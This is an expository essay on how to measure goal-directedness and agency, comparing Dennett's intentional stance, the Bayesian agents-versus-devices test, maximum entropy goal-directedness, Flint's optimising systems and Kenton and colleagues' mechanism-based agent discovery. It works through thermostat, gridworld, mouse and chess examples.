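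That answer could make agency depend on ignorance, since a cleverer observer has less need of the stance. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett replied that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they miss the pattern unless they see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, the language-model agent that books a train to Leeds could word its search in hundreds of ways and still produce the same calendar entry.

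In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a more exact test, that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record. His examples were frames of 900 dots printed in black and white stripes, with varying numbers of dots wrong. Recording a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, a shorter description gives the stripes and the nine positions, at about 10 bits per position. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their positions would take more than 900 bits, but an efficient code could still send the frame in about 730 bits plus the description of the stripes. If half are wrong, describing the stripes saves nothing, so they are no longer a real pattern in the data.

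Giving each frame a name and sending only the name doesn't shorten the message on average if all frames are equally likely. A general scheme needs a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and those names would take 900 bits on average. Inventing a goal afterwards, such as "it wanted to do exactly what it did", doesn't shorten the description either, because the observer would have to repeat the whole record to spell out that goal.

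A description can also be useful without being exact. If a quarter of the dots break the striped pattern, someone who bets on each dot by following the stripes will win three times out of four. In Dennett's example, a second bettor finds some order in the errors and predicts more accurately, but must calculate much more. Dennett held that both have found real patterns, because both make money. A goal description is therefore justified when it compresses the record of a system's behaviour and predicts its future behaviour with tolerable error. The observer's purposes determine how much error is tolerable, but the rate at which the predictions fail is a fact about the system.

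The stance can be useful even to someone who knows all the physics. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off at every tick according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. An observer who knows this rule can predict every square without error. In principle, one could build a computer out of these squares that plays chess. To predict its next move, an observer who recognised it as a chess player could look for its best move instead of following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

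Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns of belief and desire in the same person, predict equally well over the long run, and yet disagree on a crucial occasion. He thought there need not be a deeper fact about which of them was right. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter criterion based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way.

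Dennett's criterion does not specify which alternative a goal description of the test systems must outperform. Suppose someone records the temperature and a thermostat's command every minute for a day. The description "It is trying to keep the room within a degree of 68" predicts that the heater will be on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. Between 67 and 69 degrees, where the room spends most of its time, either command is compatible with the goal. The device's own rule, which uses one bit of memory, is about as short and predicts every command correctly. The goal description may therefore be better than the raw record, but it is worse than the rule.

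For the chess program, the comparison depends on whether one counts the length of a description or the effort of using it. The program's code is finite and predicts every move, so over enough games it would be a shorter exact description than the goal plus a list of exceptions. But an opponent can use the goal without running the code, which saves calculation. Knowing that A* returns a shortest route likewise saves an observer from tracing it through thousands of junctions, although the algorithm takes only a few lines to write down. Any measure of the stance's usefulness has to specify the rival description and what is being saved, such as length or calculation.

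## Two measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour

Two papers turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a goal description of a system with a direct description of its input-output rule and calculates which is more probable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better a goal description predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. The two measures can give very different results for a thermostat, whose goal description is about as probable as its input-output rule but can get the maximum score when compared with random guessing.

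### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. An observer can describe the system as a device by directly specifying an output, or a probability for each output, for every input. The observer can also describe it as an agent by specifying a function that the outputs optimise. Every system can be described both ways, so the observer has to find out which kind of description better accounts for the record.

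There are many possible devices, so the observer lists them and gives each rule d a weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1. Each rule assigns some probability to the outputs in the record, given the inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture:

M_device = Σ w(d) P(outputs | inputs, d).

The agent mixture is a similar average over utility functions. For each utility function u, the observer works out the best actions in every situation. The observer then assumes that the agent takes one of them at most steps but makes a mistake at a fraction ε of steps, and averages over the possible values of ε:

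M_agent = Σ w(u) P(outputs | inputs, u).

If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

This adds a comparison missing from Baker et al.'s inverse-planning model, which assumes that a figure has a goal and infers only what that goal is.

One purpose of the weights is to stop the observer from explaining every behaviour with a made-up goal. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal in some imagined environment, and identifies this as a challenge for the Bayesian approach. For example, the environment could be one where success becomes impossible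 if the system does anything other than what it actually does. Weighting by length deals with this example, because the description of such a goal is no shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.

The weighting creates a problem if the list of devices includes every computer program, because one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and computes the best actions. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the interpreter, so the agent description can never be favoured by more than a fixed amount, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well. But agents would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest a handicap that counts the length of each goal twice. They don't claim that one setting is correct, and they call the result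 a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Six paths through a grid

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered responded only to what was directly in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its last move. That made 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agents could have only four goals, one for each balloon.

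Each result is a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the moves. Lower is better, and a mixture that scores 1 lower than another assigned the moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
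| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The straight path has a gap of 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1. On the circular path, the device mixture does well because it learns from repetition. When the triangle first meets a situation, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 1/2 on the third and 4/7 on the fourth.

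Guessing each move at random would score ln 4, or 1.39, per step. That comes to 34.7 for the 25 circling steps, so the agent description of circling does worse than guessing. For the 100 random steps, guessing would score 138.6, better than both mixtures. The random triangle's probability of being a device was 0.92 only because the device description did slightly less badly than the agent description.

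The verdict also depends on which agents are on the list. On a sixth path, the triangle sets off toward one balloon and then turns back for another. The device mixture scores 64.49. The agent mixture scores 92.14 if each agent must keep one goal throughout, so the triangle counts as a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent mixture scores 30.30 and the triangle counts as an agent. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that goal wasn't on the list. Their comparison therefore shows that a simple rule explains the path better than a desire for balloons.

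### Why the thermostat is a near tie

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. It can be described as a device with the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating", or as an agent with the goal "keep the temperature close to the set point". Suppose the rule takes 20 bits to write down and the goal takes 22. If both predict every command correctly, the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of the device, however long the observer watches.

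For a household thermostat, this near tie would probably disappear, because the goal allows both commands between 67 and 69 degrees and so gives each a probability of one half. Every command in that range then doubles the odds in favour of the device. The observer could restore the near tie by adding a penalty for switching to the goal, but this would make the goal longer.

A* is similar, since its code and its goal are both short. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues use as an example, would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but its goal, to win at Go, can be stated in a few words. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A system can therefore do well on this measure without planning, as long as its goal is much simpler than its mechanism.

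### A probability is not a degree

A probability of 0.9 that a system is an agent is a degree of confidence, not a degree of agency. Similarly, a birdwatcher who is 90% sure that a distant bird is an eagle doesn't think it is nine-tenths eagle. Orseau and colleagues present their result as a probability, so this objection applies only to treating it as a position on a scale.

By their own results, if strength of evidence were degree of agency, the triangle that took a roundabout route would be more of an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. The first triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, but the evidence that it was an agent was stronger, with a gap of 11.49 compared with 6.85. Its distant balloon was hard to reach by accident, and this outweighed the detours.

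The probability can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the frozen gridworld policy always takes the same eight-step staircase from one corner of its 25-cell grid to the exit in the opposite corner. The figures here are illustrative and not from Orseau and colleagues, but they use the same formulas, with four possible goals and devices that look up the current cell. After one run, the probability that the policy is an agent is 0.93, because the goal usually narrows the choice to two moves, while a table that has not yet learned anything allows all four.

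But at seven of the eight cells, two ways to continue are equally short, and the policy always takes the same one. A table can learn this choice from repeated runs, whereas the goal of reaching the exit doesn't explain it. The probability falls to 0.25 after the seventh run and to about 1 in 8,500 after the tenth, even though the policy follows the same table to the same exit every time.

### The rock in the pipe

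Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to this approach, which they read as a test of whether a goal compresses the description of behaviour. The first concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, one bit describes what it did, and no goal can make that description shorter. An observer could reasonably stay undecided, since one choice is too little evidence for any verdict, but then the method can't recognise a very simple agent even if there is one.

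Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing water flow, so the method may count it as an agent. With a good list of devices, the method probably wouldn't, because the device description "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal. The objection is more convincing for systems with complicated rules. Suppose someone filled in a gridworld table by rolling dice and, by coincidence, every row led toward the exit. It would produce the same record as a trained table, so the method would give both the same probability of being an agent.

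Kenton and colleagues point out that the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, and they define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing how well different descriptions predict its behaviour. That check has a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't provide a degree either.

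### Better than chance

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function. MacDermott and colleagues made the measure continuous because Dennett treats agency as a matter of degree.

To predict behaviour from a utility function, an observer has to assume how competently the system pursues it. If the observer assumed perfection, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that the system has that goal. MEG is instead calculated using a policy for every achievable level of average utility. The policy for each level is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as possible across actions while achieving that level. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does.

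In a Markov decision process, these policies have almost the same form as the model of Baker and his co-authors:

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(a, s)),

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, allowing for similar randomness in later choices. As in that model, β sets how reliably the system picks the better action, and the observer uses whichever β predicts the system best. If n is the number of options at each decision D, the definition is

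MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

E is the average over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over its decisions. The first logarithm is high when the goal predicts the action well, and the second is the score for random guessing. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1.

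1. An observer who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69.
2. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese predicts that it will go toward it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
3. The best prediction is the true one, 0.8, which requires e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2.
4. The average logarithm of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50.
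5. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, the best β is infinite. The observer then predicts every move with certainty, and since ln 1 is 0, MEG reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time gets only 28% of that maximum.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, as does the thermostat with reversed contacts, because a negative β predicts both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither extreme is likely to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers to call such systems negatively goal-directed can put a minus sign in front of the score.

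### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If the observer fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, the average logarithm of the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the observer chose a larger scale for the utilities.

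MEG has a proven minimum of zero, which a system scores if it acts completely at random. Its proven maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only best one, or the only worst one, for the goal. In the earlier example with two routes of 10 and 11 km, A* returns the shorter one and scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with respect to route length. On a map with 1,000 possible routes and a single shortest one, the same algorithm would score 6.9 nats.

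The third property is that a system has zero MEG with respect to anything it can't affect. If nobody drives the routes that A* returns, A* has no goal-directedness toward shorter journeys, only toward shorter routes on its list. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute whether this property removes every awkward case, such as a mouse in a maze where all moves lead to the same outcome.

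MEG works for a single yes-or-no decision, as the mouse example shows, so it avoids the problem that Kenton and colleagues found with very short behaviours. But it can still give accidents a high score. If an observer treats the rock's size as a choice among ten, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores the maximum of ln 10. MEG also doesn't lower the score when a simple rule would explain the behaviour just as well, because it compares the goal only with chance.

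### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upward with probability 0.3. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

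Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score uses the points above. The unknown-utility score uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicts the policy. An observer would need the unknown-utility score for a system whose goal nobody knows, such as a recommender that may be trying to influence its users' tastes.

One experiment started with a good policy and made it act at random at a growing fraction of steps. Both scores fell toward zero. With random actions at one step in ten, the known-utility score was 2.4 nats and the unknown-utility score was 26.1. At five steps in ten they were 0.20 and 2.9, and at seven in ten they were 0.003 and 0.10.

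In the other experiment the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Squares in goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score fell by more than half, although it rose slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies succeed at a task, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

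In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. If the network can represent the real points, the best utility function it can represent should predict behaviour at least as well as the real points do. But the search can get stuck before it finds that function, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the unknown-utility score as a lower bound.

The known-utility score is also far higher for an optimal policy (37.8) than for one that acts at random at a tenth of its steps (2.4). If the runs in both experiments were equally long, the random steps lowered the score by more than 90%. This is probably because MEG treats mistakes as less likely when they lose more utility, whereas a system that occasionally acts at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, so their agent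 model would fit such a system well. The two measures can therefore give different results for a system because of their assumptions about mistakes, even when both attribute the same goal to it.

### A thermostat against a chess player

MEG seems to have the fixed zero and fixed unit that a numerical scale of agency needs, but a difficulty arises when systems have different numbers of options. The following calculation illustrates this using the definition of MEG, but it does not come from MacDermott and colleagues.

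A perfect thermostat has two options and always takes the right one when the room is too hot or too cold. If we count only those moments, it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per decision, which is the highest score it can get.

A chess player has many more options. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) reports that the number of legal moves in a position is most often near 35, with a smaller peak near 5 when the player is in check. With 35 moves, the ceiling is ln 35, or 3.56 nats. But people don't always find the best move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that versions of the chess program Stockfish chose the same move as human players between 33% and 41% of the time.

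Suppose a player with 35 possible moves finds the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other 34, with equal probability. The utility function gives 1 to the best move and 0 to the rest. The best prediction based on it has an average log probability of 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln(0.6/34), or −2.79. Random guessing scores −3.56, so MEG is the difference, 0.77 nats.

| System | Nats per decision | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
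|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect thermostat | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Player who finds the best move 40% of the time | 0.77 | 3.56 | 22% |
| Player who picks evenly among six good moves | 1.76 | 3.56 | 50% |

Both players rank above the thermostat in nats but far below it as a share of the ceiling. The first player's lead in nats is fragile, because a player who found the best move only 33% of the time would score 0.56 nats and fall below the thermostat on both measures.

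Real players probably do better than that first player, since most of their mistakes are reasonable moves. The player in the last row chooses among half a dozen good moves, Dennett's estimate of how many have any merit in a typical position. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) models a player's choice between the two best moves with the same kind of formula as MEG, so the better move becomes more likely as its advantage grows. A utility function that graded every move this way would predict a real player better than one that recognises only the best move.

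Adding up the scores for each decision changes the order again. The thermostat scores 69 nats over a hundred decisions, while the first player scores 31 over a game of 40 moves. Under a total score, a system would gain agency merely by running longer, so comparisons should at least use the score per decision.

The share of the ceiling depends on how someone counts the options, though it may seem a fairer measure for a thermostat, which has only two. Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat's two commands with 36, of which 18 turn the heater on and 18 turn it off. The device controls the room's temperature exactly as before. Its score in nats is still ln 2, because the goal narrows 36 options down to 18, but its ceiling rises to 3.58 and its share falls from 100% to 19%.

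Nats are therefore the better measure of how much a goal narrows down what a system does, and the share is the better measure of how reliably the system picks the best of its options. Either could reasonably be used to rank systems by agency. For someone who considers both important, neither the thermostat nor the chess player with six good moves has more agency than the other, because each scores higher on one measure.

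### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function gives a high value to exactly those actions. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it is strongly directed toward something the observer didn't think to measure. They therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that there is no goal.

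This is why they think scoring a language model on its text output would not be very informative. Suppose a bare language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An observer can define each token's utility as the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With β = 1, this "goal" reproduces the model's output distribution exactly. If the model's uncertainty about the next token averages 2 nats, it scores ln 50,000 − 2, or 8.8 nats per token, far more than the chess players. But a program that printed the same token forever would score the maximum of 10.8 nats per token. Such a score measures how predictable the text is, whether or not the system uses the text to achieve anything.

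For a language-model agent, the observer can choose a variable outside the text, such as the entry in the user's calendar. The utility function also has to include the user's request. One person may ask for the cheapest train to Leeds and another for the fastest. No fixed preference among calendar entries would predict what the agent does for both, but a utility function that values a match between the request and the entry could. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any system that receives its goal as an instruction.

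Even with the right variables, the calculation may be impossible in practice. The observer must be able to run different policies in the environment and measure the results, which is easy in a grid of 40 squares. A record of past behaviour isn't enough, though a causal model of the environment isn't required. For an agent that can write any command and run it on the internet, the observer would have to estimate the value of an enormous number of possible actions, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG may be intractable in such settings.

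A system may also score low because it lacks the ability to reach a goal, not because it isn't pursuing one, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Fitting β allows for imperfect performance but doesn't separate these explanations, whereas *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

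The last limit is that MEG averages over the situations a system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores. If they differ only in their first move, that move may take them to different parts of the environment, where one behaves sensibly and the other doesn't. A change in the environment can also alter a single policy's score. The frozen gridworld policy that keeps taking its detour after someone removes the wall would score high before the removal and lower after it, although its table is the same. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on how far an observer can predict a system's choices after such a change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate a system's real goals from goals that happen to fit its behaviour in one setting, but they leave that to future work.

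## Keeping a goal when circumstances change

Whether a system keeps pursuing its goal in a changed environment depends on what changes. If someone holds the front door open for a minute in January, the thermostat runs the heater until the room is warm again. The cold air is a disturbance, which changes the state of the world but not the effects of actions. Replacing the heater with an air conditioner is a change in consequences, because the "on" command now has a different effect, and the thermostat responds to a cold room by making it colder.

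A system can keep pursuing its goal after a disturbance but fail when the consequences of its actions change. If someone moves the frozen gridworld policy to a different cell, it looks up that cell's row in its table and heads for the exit. If someone reverses its controls, so that a step north takes it south, it follows the same table away from the exit until it is stuck in the opposite corner. Calling its goal "robust" therefore tells us very little unless we say which kind of change it is robust to.

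### Recovering from a push

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. For a ball rolling in a valley, the basin is every position in the valley and the target is the bottom.

One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of 2 by finding the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope of this function at its current guess, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the program still reaches the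 same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

Flint writes that the initial guess can be any number, but his program's basin doesn't include every number. If the guess is −1, the program settles on −1.41421, which also squares to 2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns 0. From 100, the first step overshoots to about −3,900, and the guesses then grow without limit. Flint accepts that every basin is limited. Saying that a system "recovers from disturbances" is therefore not very informative without specifying which disturbances and how large.

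A* lacks this kind of recovery. In the earlier example, the route through junction A totals 10 km and the route through B totals 11 km. If someone changes the recorded home-to-B distance from 4 km to 1 km during the search, the route through B appears to total 8 km. A* then returns that route because it never rechecks the distance. A* also doesn't help a driver who takes a wrong turn unless it is run again from the new position, as it is in a satnav. The chess program does better because it searches again after every move by its opponent.

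Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with a continuous gradient from a ball alone in a valley to a ball with a capable robot. The ball alone recovers from changes to its position and speed, but a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint notes that the robot also adds weak points, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a rolling ball. The barrier changes where rolling downhill leads, so Flint's "perturbations" include changes in consequences as well as disturbances.

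Billiard balls and satellites fail Flint's test. Moving one ball during play changes the final arrangement, and a satellite knocked into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one. A tree passes easily because it can regrow from a stump, but no part of it steers the rest. Flint therefore applies his definition to whole systems and treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. With a thermostat, the optimising system is the device, the heater and the room together.

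He also asks whether a tiny change to a system could give it a different target while leaving it just as robust, a property he calls retargetability. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, as does giving A* a new destination or changing a few words in a language-model agent's instructions. But sending the gridworld policy to the opposite corner would mean rewriting nearly all of its 25 rows. The thermostat is therefore more retargetable than the policy, although the policy can carry out a sequence of different steps to reach its goal.

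### Persistence and plasticity

The biologist McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, divides recovery into persistence, which is returning to a path after an error, and plasticity, which is finding the same path from different starting points. He discusses thermostats and torpedoes alongside animals looking for food. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, introduced quantitative measures of goal-directedness instead of seeking necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

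A dung beetle leaving a dung pile has both properties. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes how it keeps its course over stones, through grass and even across an experimenter's hand, and how it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. It steers by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters used shields to block beetles' view upwards, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile. Their ability to recover therefore depends on an outside signal as well as on their own nervous systems, just as a thermostat depends on a working sensor.

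The range of starting points also matters. A thermostat that controls only a heater can bring a room up from 50 degrees to 68, but in a heatwave it can only stay off. The gridworld policy can start from any of its 25 cells.

Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but they consider its agency negligible. On their account, agency requires control from within. They grade it by how many levels of control a system contains, where a larger structure directs a smaller one inside it, and by how deeply these levels are nested. A rock has no such levels, a bacterium has a few, since it controls the flagellum that propels it, a beetle has more, and a person has more still. They even attribute some agency to a hurricane, because its rotating winds direct the eye at its centre.

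They therefore reach the surprising conclusion that a bacterium climbing toward food has less agency than one wandering where there is no trail to follow, since the food partly controls the climbing bacterium's movement. They endorse this conclusion and add that the wandering bacterium eventually starves. But if agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, the bacterium has the same capacity in both places and can use it only where there is a trail. It is also unclear how to count levels in software. A neural network may have a hundred layers, but each layer passes its results to the next instead of containing it.

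### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a process hits. Someone first ranks the possible outcomes by preference, then works out how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without any optimisation:

optimisation power = log₂(1 / P(outcome at least as good)).

Suppose a room without a thermostat would be equally likely to end up in any of 32 temperature bands, and the thermostat keeps it in the best one. The chance of doing that well without the thermostat is 1/32, so the thermostat's optimisation power is 5 bits, with each bit halving the chance. If the thermostat kept the room in only the fourth-best band, the chance of doing at least as well without it would be 4/32, and it would score 3 bits.

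The answer depends on what would have happened without the thermostat.

| Without the thermostat | Chance of the best band | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The room is equally likely to be in any of 32 bands | 1/32 | 5 |
| Good insulation keeps it within 8 bands, all equally likely | 1/8 | 3 |
| Mild weather keeps it in the best band half the time | 1/2 | 1 |
| A second thermostat would do the same job | 1 | 0 |

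The device and the resulting temperature are the same in every row. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows the baseline to be what would happen if the system either did nothing or took some default action. A thermostat's default could be leaving the heater off or leaving it on, and these would give different scores in most weather.

Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect when people judge machines. People give a machine little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it, because their baseline already includes human intelligence. On a map with 1,000 possible routes and one shortest route, A* scores about 10 bits against a baseline of choosing at random, but only 1 bit against a driver who would toss a coin between the shortest route and one other.

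MEG compares a system's choices with random ones, whereas optimisation power is calculated from the outcome. Optimisation power could therefore be high even when nothing steered towards that outcome. Flint discusses the researcher Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in an arrangement that would be very unlikely if they could be anywhere. Some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser, but it fails Flint's test because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

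An observer can also invent a preference after the fact. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if the observer says the coin "wanted" exactly that sequence. Like Dennett, Yudkowsky requires the goal to shorten the description of what happens. He adds that there must be no better description without a goal. We don't need a goal to describe a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is enough.

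### The mouse on the ice

Recovering from a push doesn't show that a system is an agent, because a ball in a valley also rolls back when pushed. Under Kenton and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy. It goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there, so its chance is

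0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The same calculation gives the best choice after the ice or the cheese changes.

| Goes the way it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse should choose the side where it doesn't want to go. A mouse that learned this would be responding to the effects of its choices. A toy that always rolled right would do just as well as the mouse in the first row, but it would still roll right in the third.

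Kenton and colleagues make the idea exact with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables record what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. A single slip changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse could not have prepared for it. But the mouse has a chance to learn when a mechanism changes, as when the ice becomes more slippery and stays that way over many trials.

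An experimenter could then test the mouse as follows:

1. Change p or q for long enough that the mouse can learn about it, holding the other mechanisms fixed, and see whether its decision rule changes.
2. Hand out cheese without regard to where the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, and move the cheese again. If its decision rule still changes, it wasn't changing for the sake of what the choice would achieve.

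If the mouse passes, the procedure labels its choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their full algorithm correctly identifies every agent and its goals. One assumption is that agents always choose an optimal policy for their circumstances, so the proof doesn't cover a real mouse that adapts only most of the time.

### Verdicts on the thermostat and the frozen policy

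Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when a heater starts cooling. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The paper also concludes that a frozen reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent, because it would need retraining before it behaved differently, but that the training process is. Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

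The two successes have different explanations, however. If someone reverses the gridworld's controls and reruns the training program, the program finds a new table without anyone telling it how. With the thermostat, human designers do all the adapting. If their work counted, the rock that blocks a pipe would also pass as long as a plumber had chosen it, because the plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe. Passing only with the designers' help therefore shows little about the thermostat itself.

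An engineer could also build a thermostat that adapts a little by checking the temperature ten minutes after switching on and swapping its two commands if the room has become colder. It would cope with the air conditioner, but not if someone rewired it to control a lamp and left the heater on a separate switch. A system's degree of agency could be the share of such changes it can handle. Kenton and colleagues don't propose this, and the share would depend on which changes were included.

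### A new map and a changed command

If a bridge closes and A* receives an updated map, it returns a different route. Whether its policy has changed depends on whether we count the map as part of the input. If we do, the policy is still "return the shortest route on whatever map you receive". If we treat the map as fixed background and count only the start and destination as inputs, A* now follows a different rule for getting from one to the other.

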